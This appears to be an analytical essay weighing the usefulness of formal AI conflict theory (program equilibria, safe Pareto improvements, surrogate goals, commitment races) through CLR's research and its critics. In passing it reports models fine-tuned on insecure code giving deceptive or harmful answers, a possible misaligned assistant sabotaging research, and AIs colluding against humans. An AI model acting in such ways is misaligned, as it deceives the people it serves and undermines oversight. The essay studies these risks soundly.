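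Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner needed Tennenholtz's model, in which players submit programs that can read each other, but not his theorem. The theorem matters most in a single round, when nobody can punish a player afterwards, whereas over ten rounds a program can react to the last move. They also calculated how the mix of agents would change if the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma either the honest agents or the deceivers could. They call such results "approximate program equilibria", but in a program equilibrium no player could do better by switching to any other program, and they compared only three types of agent. They don't cite Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium*, although a later paper of his, on agents that cooperate with similar opponents, inspired one of their side experiments.

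Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, does discuss the 2019 result, in arguing for abandoning programs. He points out that comparing texts is brittle and that proofs have worked only for agents written in a special-purpose language. In an open tournament in 2013, where programs received each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly. Glass credits Oesterheld with identifying the robust alternative, which is simulation with a random element. But he thinks a sensible entrant today would ask an AI to summarise the opponent's code, in which case players might as well submit the summary instead.

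His tournament therefore used nine strategies written in ordinary prose. For every pair, Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided whether the first strategy would split a sum equally with the second or keep it all. "Mirror", which shares with any strategy that would share with it, came first, and "Selfish", which never shares, came last.

When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. Oesterheld resolves this by adding a small chance of unconditional cooperation. Glass left the decision to the language model, which had Mirror share with itself. He needed the concept of conditional commitment and a model of his own, while the theorem helped explain a problem that his method avoids.

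### What later work took from the SPI theorems

The 2022 theorems have mainly led to more theorems. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the 2022 paper's rules for comparing games with the same structure to prove that a new game is an SPI. Under these rules, if we can infer the outcome of a second game from that of a first, and the outcome of a third from that of the second, we can compare the first game directly with the third. This is use of a specific result in the strictest sense, but Oesterheld also proved the original.

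*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* extends the framework to outsiders. Suppose you must choose which of two games your friends Alice and Bob will play. You may be able to show that one is better for them even if each game has several equilibria and you can't tell which they will reach. The paper suggests that people who design rules for others could compare rules in the same way. This could be useful well outside AI, though so far it is only a proposal.

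The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) uses the 2024 theorem partly to identify what could go wrong if its assumptions don't hold. The theorem leaves out cases where one agent commits first. If SPIs are harder to make attractive in those cases, a developer who waits too long may lose the chance to use one. The theorem also requires agents to verify each other's programs. If they can't do this as fully as it requires, but surrogate goals work without that level of verification, giving an AI its surrogate goal early enough would become a priority. Someone could think of these questions without the theorem, but its assumptions make them easier to find.

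CLR has also become more critical of the standard assumption that agents play an equilibrium. One of its 2026 posts argues that this assumption confuses researchers, and that they would do better to consider what each agent believes and what consequences it expects.

### Surrogate goals in language models

When Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal, they knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals or SPIs. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. If a model gives in three times in ten to a threat of a $100 smear campaign, it should give in just as often to a threat to burn $100.

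One method was to explain this to the model. Another was to fine-tune it, that is, train it further on examples of the desired responses. A third was to split the task into three prompts, which asked the model to detect a threat against the surrogate goal, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. By the last step, the model no longer saw that the original threat was harmless, so that knowledge could not make it bolder. A fourth was to fine-tune a model to do the translation.

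They tested the methods on their 101 threat scenarios and on 1,216 others in which money might burn but nobody was using this as a threat. The surrogate goal should have made no difference in the scenarios without a threat.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | Poor | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
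| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three separate prompts | Close second | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |

The comparison between the last two methods is rough. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, an old model, which refused so many translations that only 55 of its 101 scenarios had three-prompt results. The models could also only give in or refuse, and each threat to burn money had an obvious counterpart. In a dispute between three parties, the counterpart might be much less clear.

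The experiment also didn't include a threatener who had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. Baumann's 2017 blog post contains all the theory needed to design the test, so the experiment used the concept. But it is also connected to the 2022 theorems, because they assume a representative that treats two matching games alike, and Oesterheld and colleagues were trying to build one.

### Tests of rash commitments

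In February 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, outside participants told it to do more to clear up conceptual confusions and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April.

The agenda proposes testing whether models recommend commitments that would needlessly rule out an SPI. For example, an AI adviser might tell a government to commit irrevocably to fighting if talks fail, which would rule out a simulated war. It also proposes testing whether models fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable, misunderstand the definition even after reading it, or are too confident about questions experts disagree on. CLR wants to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between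 agents that delegate to other agents.

*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow, next steps and a rough idea of what counts as a clear failure. CLR's summaries of this early work give no failure rates. In the agenda, CLR reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of context. It also expects that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and doesn't know how much we can learn about future models from today's.

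These tests depend on the theory to different degrees. A researcher can recognise a rash commitment with only the concept of a commitment race. Testing whether a model can identify an SPI requires the exact definition. It is harder to grade a model's reasoning about whether other agents would agree to an SPI, because the 2024 theorem rests on disputed assumptions.

CLR is building a benchmark to measure how well AI systems can do SPI research, and this uses theorems more directly. The planned tasks include proving results in models of SPIs, finding and repairing errors in theoretical claims, and reproducing CLR's unpublished results. CLR needs theorems to set and mark these tasks. It intends to keep the benchmark private for now, partly because it worries that releasing it would help companies improve their models' general reasoning.

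### Who is doing the work

The agenda also includes a planned "pitch" to technical staff at AI companies who decide on training, deployment and commitments. It would explain SPIs, show examples of models undermining them, and suggest cheap precautions, such as including good material about SPIs in training data. CLR says it does not want to push for expensive changes at this stage. A company that took such a precaution because of the pitch would be making instrumental use of the research, though adding explanations to training data would hardly require a theorem.

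By summer, CLR said progress was "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". It ran a four-week online course in August, partly to find people to hire. Of its eight summer research fellows, one was working on SPIs and six on "model personas", CLR's other main research programme.

That programme studies the characters that language models take on and how training can make them malevolent. In its best-known experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some then gave harmful or deceptive answers to up to half of a set of unrelated questions. The work needs no game theory. For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists nine publications on model personas, including four papers. It lists six on SPIs, all of them posts, agendas or plans. This may only mean that experiments on existing models are easier to turn into papers, but it does show that most of the organisation's recent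 research has been on personas.

DiGiovanni has also posted plans for SPI research in 2027. CLR expects to spend significant time on them, but it is still asking experts for feedback and wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed.

Kovařík, who had earlier criticised how researchers frame surrogate goals, commented on the April agenda that he had thought about SPIs a lot but "always ended up prioritising other research", because he hadn't found good enough ways to make progress. He suggested that CLR list example scenarios in which it would expect SPIs to help, assuming most of the agenda had already succeeded. This is only one person's experience, but he knows the theory well. He has continued to work with Oesterheld and Conitzer on games in which players simulate each other, so his difficulty was not a lack of interest in formal work.

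### The charge for each kind of use

The critics are right about instrumental use in deployed systems: none of the work described here puts any of the four results into one, and even the planned pitch to companies includes very few requests that depend on a theorem. But later research has used the theorems. Sauerberg and Oesterheld needed the 2022 results for their proofs, and Duclaux and colleagues needed the earlier theory of program games. The second example is better evidence of wider usefulness because it involves a different group of researchers.

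The charge that the theorems went unused is weakest for conceptual use, but definitions and models deserve most of the credit for that use. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied a new kind of game because Tennenholtz had described it, and they could have run the same experiment if he had proved nothing about it. They had no connection with CLR's research on SPIs, whereas the people who tested surrogate goals in language models included Oesterheld and Clifton, who were both connected with that research. The concept of program equilibrium has therefore spread further than the concept of an SPI, which is a problem for a defence that relies on the field's own concepts.

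There is little sign of symbolic use, where people cite research to justify a decision they have already made. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner apply the term "approximate program equilibria" loosely to stable populations of agents, but they do not use it to justify an earlier decision. A clearer case would be if an AI company mentioned SPIs in a safety policy without changing what its systems may commit to.

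## The defence, premise by premise

People who defend AI conflict theory by pointing to its concepts are making several claims at once. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Researchers and policymakers adopted the field's concepts.
2. They did so because of this literature.
3. Adopting the concepts led them to make different decisions.
4. The changes were improvements.
5. Producing the concepts required formal work.
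6. The work did more good than the same people and money would have done elsewhere.

Suppose a defender gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. A defender who claims only that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has done useful work can drop the fifth premise. If a war between AI systems would be terrible enough, even a small chance of having helped to prevent one might justify the work. But anyone defending the theorem-proving in particular needs the fifth premise. The sixth is hard for anyone to avoid, since others working on AI risk also claim a small chance of preventing something terrible.

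### Adoption and its cause

The best evidence of adoption is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which names the commitment race and describes the main idea behind safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Critics can answer that documents written for governments contain almost none of the field's terms, and that some of that paper's contributors had helped to develop the concepts. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because ideas usually spread through the people who work on them. If Clifton helped to persuade dozens of researchers outside CLR to include commitment in the paper, he influenced them. But to know whether they kept using the concepts, we would have to look at what they later wrote without him.

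Showing that the literature caused the adoption is harder, because other people were having the same ideas. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar to surrogate goals. Kokotajlo described *The Commitment Races problem* as an attempt to "generalize and articulate" a problem that others had been discussing since 2009. If someone else would have published an idea three years later, the first person to publish it deserves credit only for making it available three years earlier.

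A defender could reply that stating a problem clearly is most of the work. People can't easily cite or teach something that exists only in scattered conversations, and *Multi-Agent Risks* did cite Kokotajlo's post. I think this reply succeeds for the name and the points Kokotajlo added, but not for credible commitment, which was already well known.

### Different decisions

Some researchers have clearly chosen projects because of these concepts. Oesterheld and colleagues would not have tried to give language models a surrogate goal if nobody had thought of surrogate goals. Kokotajlo's post also prompted a proposal for a compulsory delay before announced commitments become binding. Each party then confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this decision depend on what the others decide. Two parties who had both announced that they would take 6 of the 10 units would discover the conflict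 before either was bound. The delay would also create new races, according to the proposal.

The problem is that these examples mostly show the field influencing itself. Oesterheld originally proposed surrogate goals, and Clifton supervised the work on the delay. Outside the field, CLR hasn't yet written its pitch to AI companies, so it is unlikely to have changed their decisions.

Defenders reply that it's too early to expect results. The theory is about AI systems that can bind themselves in high-stakes negotiations, and companies have not yet had to decide what such systems may commit to. That is a reasonable defence, but it turns the third premise into a prediction that the concepts will change decisions. Anyone who relies on it can't also say that they already have.

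### Whether the new terms are better

A new way of describing a problem can also be worse than the old one. The most interesting doubts of this kind come from inside CLR, where DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) that several common terms mislead people who study AI bargaining.

DiGiovanni starts by asking why two AI agents, Alice and Bob, would ever make incompatible demands if they can make credible conditional commitments and have overcome any problems with private information. One answer is "equilibrium selection", meaning that the game has several equilibria and the agents may aim for different ones. DiGiovanni thinks this identifies the problem without explaining it. He wants researchers to list what each agent could do, ask how it expects the other to respond and why, and then work out which option it would prefer. He calls the result a mechanistic explanation.

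For example, Bob could avoid a clash by looking up Alice's program on a server before he chooses his own. But Alice can add a clause to her program that demands more if Bob has looked. She reasons that someone who looks probably plans to adapt to what he finds, and so will give way. Bob can work out that she has this incentive, so he may decide not to look.

In the race for ten units, for example, suppose that if Bob has not looked, Alice's program demands 6 with probability *p* and otherwise settles for 4. Bob gets 6(1 − *p*) on average by demanding 6 without looking. If Alice's program ignored whether he looked, he could look, accept 4 when she demanded 6, and demand 6 when she would settle for 4. He would then average 6 − 2*p*, so looking would never hurt him. With the extra clause, she demands 6 whenever he looks, and he gets 4. He now does better by not looking if *p* is below 1/3.

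Bob therefore benefits from ignorance only because Alice can tell that he is ignorant. One possible remedy is a server that hides who has looked. Knowing only that the agents have an equilibrium selection problem would not suggest this remedy. The server may not work, since DiGiovanni notes that Alice might be able to check directly whether Bob's choice depended on her demands, but a designer now knows to investigate what Alice can learn about Bob's ignorance.

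Bob's other options have similar weaknesses. He could submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but Alice could then write her program to demand more from such programs. He could also hope that she reasons enough like him for them to arrive at compatible demands without communicating, but DiGiovanni argued in 2023 that even very capable agents may not reason that much alike.

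DiGiovanni uses the same incentive to argue against predicting that AI bargainers will play a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy, but Alice and Bob may each have a reason not to learn the other's strategy until they have committed to their own. He considers the objection that rational agents can learn to predict each other from past behaviour, which has some support from theorems from the 1990s. He answers that Alice would have to extrapolate from decisions Bob made when the stakes were lower and his beliefs about other agents were different. She also can't rely on imagining herself in his place, because there may be several kinds of rational agent, each good at predicting only its own kind.

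DiGiovanni is gentler about the term "commitment races". He finds it helpful in some contexts, but "loaded with associations" that his own argument doesn't need. He doesn't say what they are, but speed is an obvious candidate, since people expect the fastest runner to win a race, whereas Bob's difficulty is that Alice responds to what he knows. Kokotajlo had already explained that coming first need not mean acting earlier by the clock, so a reader who takes "race" too literally has misunderstood him. DiGiovanni's more awkward remark is that he knows of no public writing that precisely spells out the argument about Alice and Bob, although people had been using the term for about seven years by then.

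Taking the phrase "bargaining power" too literally leads to a different mistake. DiGiovanni uses the phrase himself as shorthand, but a reader may assume from it that any opportunity to make conflict less harmful must reduce one side's power. SPIs are a counterexample. If Alice demands more from Bob's renegotiation program than she would have demanded from his default, she loses the chance to renegotiate, so she has no reason to exploit his willingness to renegotiate.

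This mistake could lead somebody to reject a good deal. In one example, Alice has committed to taking part in an SPI if Bob's program meets certain conditions. An analyst who thinks of Bob as "moving first" might conclude that he should ignore all such offers, since responding to one would mean moving second. But Bob has no reason to avoid all information about Alice's program just because some of it would weaken him. DiGiovanni says that he made the example up, that he knows of no researcher who has argued this way, and that the real examples would take too long to explain. The essay shows how the terms could mislead people, but gives little evidence of how often they have.

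The defence can reply that correcting a misleading term is itself conceptual progress. I find this convincing for "bargaining power", because the counterexample is one of the field's own concepts, and a researcher who had never heard of SPIs would have had more trouble seeing what was wrong with the assumption.

The field deserves less credit for "equilibrium". DiGiovanni quotes David Pearce, a game theorist who warned in 1984 that when several strategies are reasonable, the players' expectations may not match. Pearce mentioned nuclear wars between superpowers as a case where players have no precedents to guide them. Scholars in what is now called epistemic game theory had identified the weakness decades before CLR existed. DiGiovanni contributed a new reason for it, which is that programs can react to what the other side knows.

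The reply also needs a stricter test of progress. If introducing a term and warning people against it both count, the fourth premise will always be true. A fairer test is whether a concept corrects a mistake people actually make. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* provides better evidence of this, because it responds to claims DiGiovanni had seen other people make. One such claim is that cooperation between AI systems is basically a Prisoner's Dilemma. He describes such dilemmas as "posed by nature", which means that better technology can solve them. Other agents pose bargaining problems, and their abilities may improve as fast as yours. A developer who knows the difference won't assume that better commitment devices are enough to secure cooperation.

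This improves the reasoning, even though DiGiovanni and the people he corrects all think smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

### What formal work added

The fifth premise is false as stated, because Kokotajlo's commitment races and Baumann's surrogate goals were both first published in informal posts. Only the exact concept of an SPI came from formal work.

A defender can instead claim only that formal work was needed to find out which versions of the concepts hold up. This weaker premise also fits the historical precedent better, since much of the mathematics of commitment came after Schelling's examples.

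Surrogate goals illustrate this. The informal advice is to treat a threat against the gravel like a threat against the city. DiGiovanni makes this exact by adding a number, α. The system is as likely to give in to a gravel threat that would cost the extortionist 1 to carry out as to an equally credible city threat that would cost him α. If α is above 1, he can make an equally effective threat at lower cost by switching to the gravel, which compensates him for the risk that the system doesn't really care about gravel.

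We can use the earlier figures to see how much doubt this covers. The extortionist demands 3, and the system refuses one time in ten. He would lose 2 by attacking the city, and he expects 2.5 from threatening it. Suppose he thinks the system would ignore gravel threats with probability *e*, and that he carries out every threat that fails. If he loses *c* by scattering the gravel, he expects (1 − *e*)(2.7 − 0.1*c*) − *ec* from threatening to do so.

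| Cost of scattering gravel | α | Doubt at which he goes back to the city |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | About 1.05 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 0 | No limit | 7.4% |

Even when the gravel threat has no downside for him, he will threaten the city if he thinks there is more than a 7.4 per cent chance that the surrogate goal is a bluff. A larger α also means he loses less from a refusal, so he may risk a higher demand. The phrase "treat the two threats alike" leaves out both the choice of α and the need for so much trust. Baumann had already used a model to show that the parties' private information makes α difficult to choose.

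Formalisation also exposed errors in more ambitious proposals, such as the flaw Finnveden found in the 2024 algorithm for renegotiation. I think this counts as a contribution even though the formal work created the algorithm and hence the error, because the informal version of the proposal has the same flaw. "Always offer the other side something better than war" sounds like good advice, but the other side can exploit the offer, and this is easier to miss when nobody has written down exactly who receives it.

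Kovařík's work is a better example for the sceptic. He set out to formalise objections to surrogate goals and SPIs, but said that the objections were not new. Most already appeared in the posts and the paper he was discussing. Formalising them made them easier to examine, but the originators had noticed them without it.

Formal models sometimes help with verbal ones, too. When DiGiovanni turned the program game into his general picture of AI bargaining, he could see which assumptions to relax because earlier theorists had stated them. That supports the weaker premise, but a clear definition of a program game would have been enough, even without theorems about it.

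### Leaving the problem to future AIs

The last premise is about how this work compares with the alternatives. One alternative is to concentrate on *intent alignment*, which means building AI systems that try to do what their overseers want, and then let those systems work out how to avoid conflict.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) lists conditions under which that would be a mistake. First, at least some AGIs must be likely to end up in conflict, perhaps because they don't see conflict as a loss, or because they are capable enough to fight but not to avoid fighting. Second, intent alignment must either not be enough to prevent conflicts that the overseers would reject on reflection, or not be needed to reduce them.

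Allan Dafoe gives the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" to the contrary view that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that agents who can commit credibly and disclose private information could avoid some kinds of conflict, but thinks these abilities would not be enough when agents fail to coordinate their demands or have preferences that favour conflict, such as spite. Even where commitment and disclosure would work, strategic pressure may make them risky to adopt early on.

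A reader raised the question again in 2026, in a comment on the LessWrong version of CLR's agenda for research on SPIs. The reader admitted not having read the whole agenda, but asked why powerful AIs would not figure all this out themselves, and what we could learn about such AIs from tests on current ones. The reader added that too few people work on the conceptual side of alignment to explore every interesting idea, and that CLR should do something more obviously likely to matter.

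DiGiovanni had already accepted in the agenda that SPIs "will likely be used by default". He answered that AIs, or the humans overseeing them, might make a commitment that rules out SPIs before anyone understands them. It's also unclear whether ordinary progress will make AIs reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. He defended the tests by pointing out that AI safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones. He did not expect the argument to be very compelling on its own, because he had written the agenda for people who already share CLR's priorities.

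Kokotajlo gave a similar reply to people who thought any AI able to kill everyone would be smart enough to stay out of commitment races. He hoped they were right, but wanted to think it through first.

The argument about early commitments is a good answer to anyone who wants to leave everything to future AIs, because even a wiser successor can't undo a binding commitment. But the argument only justifies work that has to be done early. For instance, developers may need to know soon whether a system must adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any demands. Nobody needed to know early that finding certain SPIs is NP-complete, and a capable AI could have proved it later without harm.

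DiGiovanni accepts this division of labour. He wants to leave some questions to AI research assistants because they seem less urgent or harder to make progress on now. One is how an AI's attitude to decision theory might affect its willingness to use SPIs. He isn't very worried that a misaligned assistant would sabotage the research, since SPIs are supposed to benefit every party.

His concession also limits how much good the work can do. Suppose AIs would use SPIs in 90 per cent of the cases where these would help, and early research prevents a fifth of the remaining failures. The research would then make a difference in 2 per cent of cases. These percentages are invented, and making a difference in 2 per cent of the most destructive conflicts in history could still do a great deal of good. But to establish the sixth premise, someone would have to base such an estimate on evidence and compare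 it with estimates for other work.

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* doesn't attempt this. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its list of conditions as a first step, and expects the real disagreements to be about how likely and how large the conflicts are and how well particular interventions work. It also leaves aside the possibility that AIs which are better at cooperating may be better at colluding against humans. The sixth premise may be true, but its defenders have mostly explained how it could be true rather than shown that it is.

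### Can the defence fail?

Defenders of almost any unused theory can claim that it supplied concepts, because all theories introduce some vocabulary and somebody outside the field will probably have used a few of the words. The replies to the objections above make this claim even harder to test. A defender can say that people who don't use a term may have absorbed the idea without it, that it's too early to tell if their decisions haven't changed, and that correcting a misleading term is progress. Each reply is sensible in some cases, but a defender who can use any of them whenever needed can't be proved wrong.

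The defence can fail if its supporters say in advance what would change their minds. These observations would count against it:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders adopted the concepts | New reports on multi-agent risk, by people with no ties to the originators, don't draw the same distinctions under any name |
| This literature caused the adoption | People who use the concepts say they learned them from Schelling, Fearon or a course in international relations |
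| Adoption changes decisions | CLR makes its pitch to AI companies, and none of them takes even the cheapest precautions |
| The changes are improvements | People or models that have read about SPIs recommend rash commitments as often as those that have not |
| Formal work was needed to test the concepts | Researchers who use only verbal arguments and small numerical examples find the same mistakes |
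| The effort was well spent | AI assistants can soon reproduce the field's results, before anyone has needed them |

No single observation would settle the matter, since an AI company might, for example, ignore good advice. But if most of these things happened, it would be unreasonable to keep crediting the theory with changing how people think.

CLR is already planning work that could provide some of the evidence. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether language models behave better when given material about SPIs. To test the fourth premise fairly, researchers would also have to give other models an equally long text on ordinary negotiation, because any reminder to think carefully might help. If both groups made the same number of rash commitments, the concept would not have added much.

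The benchmark for AI research assistants could also test the last premise, since it will include results that CLR has not published. A model that reproduced them unaided would strengthen the case for having left the work until later, but wouldn't prove it, because the model might have learned how to think about the problem from CLR's published posts. CLR plans to use the benchmark internally, so critics may never see the scores.

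The excuse that it is too early to judge also needs an end date. Schelling's influence took decades to become clear, but people who expect transformative AI soon can't ask for that long. If AI systems begin to negotiate over important things before their developers have considered what the systems may commit to, the concepts will have made no difference, even though they were available in time.

### Past value and future value

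Even if all six premises are true, the field may already have found its best concepts, in which case more of the same work would achieve much less. To make a case to a funder deciding what to support next year, supporters of further conceptual research need evidence that valuable concepts remain to be found and that people should look for them now.

There is some evidence that new distinctions are still appearing. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni separates three properties that people could easily confuse when they say an SPI doesn't change an agent's demands. An arrangement is *demand-preserving* if adding the SPI to an agent's program doesn't change what the program demands. This is weaker than participation independence or foreknowledge independence, which also restrict how the agent chose the program.

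These distinctions matter if agents refuse SPIs that encourage higher demands. But all three refine a concept from 2021, and DiGiovanni is not sure he will keep the definitions or some of the names. They are stronger evidence that a known idea still needs work than that another idea as important as the SPI remains undiscovered.

Cleo Nardo, who posts about AI safety on LessWrong, has suggested that the field as a whole may be producing fewer new ideas. In Nardo's example, someone maintaining a glossary of AI safety would once have added terms quite often, but would have had little to add in the previous 6 to 12 months. Nardo offered this as an impression for others to dispute. The number of new terms is also a poor measure of progress, since a field that coins fewer may have run out of ideas or may have begun to test the ones it has.

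The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the study of AI conflict with earlier arguments about alignment. Writers such as Nick Bostrom first had to show that a highly intelligent AI could have bad goals, because many people thought this was impossible. Most of the discussion later moved to detailed technical reasons for expecting bad goals. If conflict research is following the same path, the next useful contribution may be an estimate of how often particular conflicts would occur, or an experiment on real systems, instead of another concept.

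A funder could also pay CLR to explain the concepts it already has. The pitch to AI companies may be worth supporting even if it produces no new concepts and the field's past influence turns out to be small, because it would be cheap and would concern decisions that developers might not be able to reverse. Proving more theorems about SPIs needs a separate justification, especially if AI assistants may soon be able to do it. DiGiovanni thinks the range of conceptual tasks they can help with might grow quickly.
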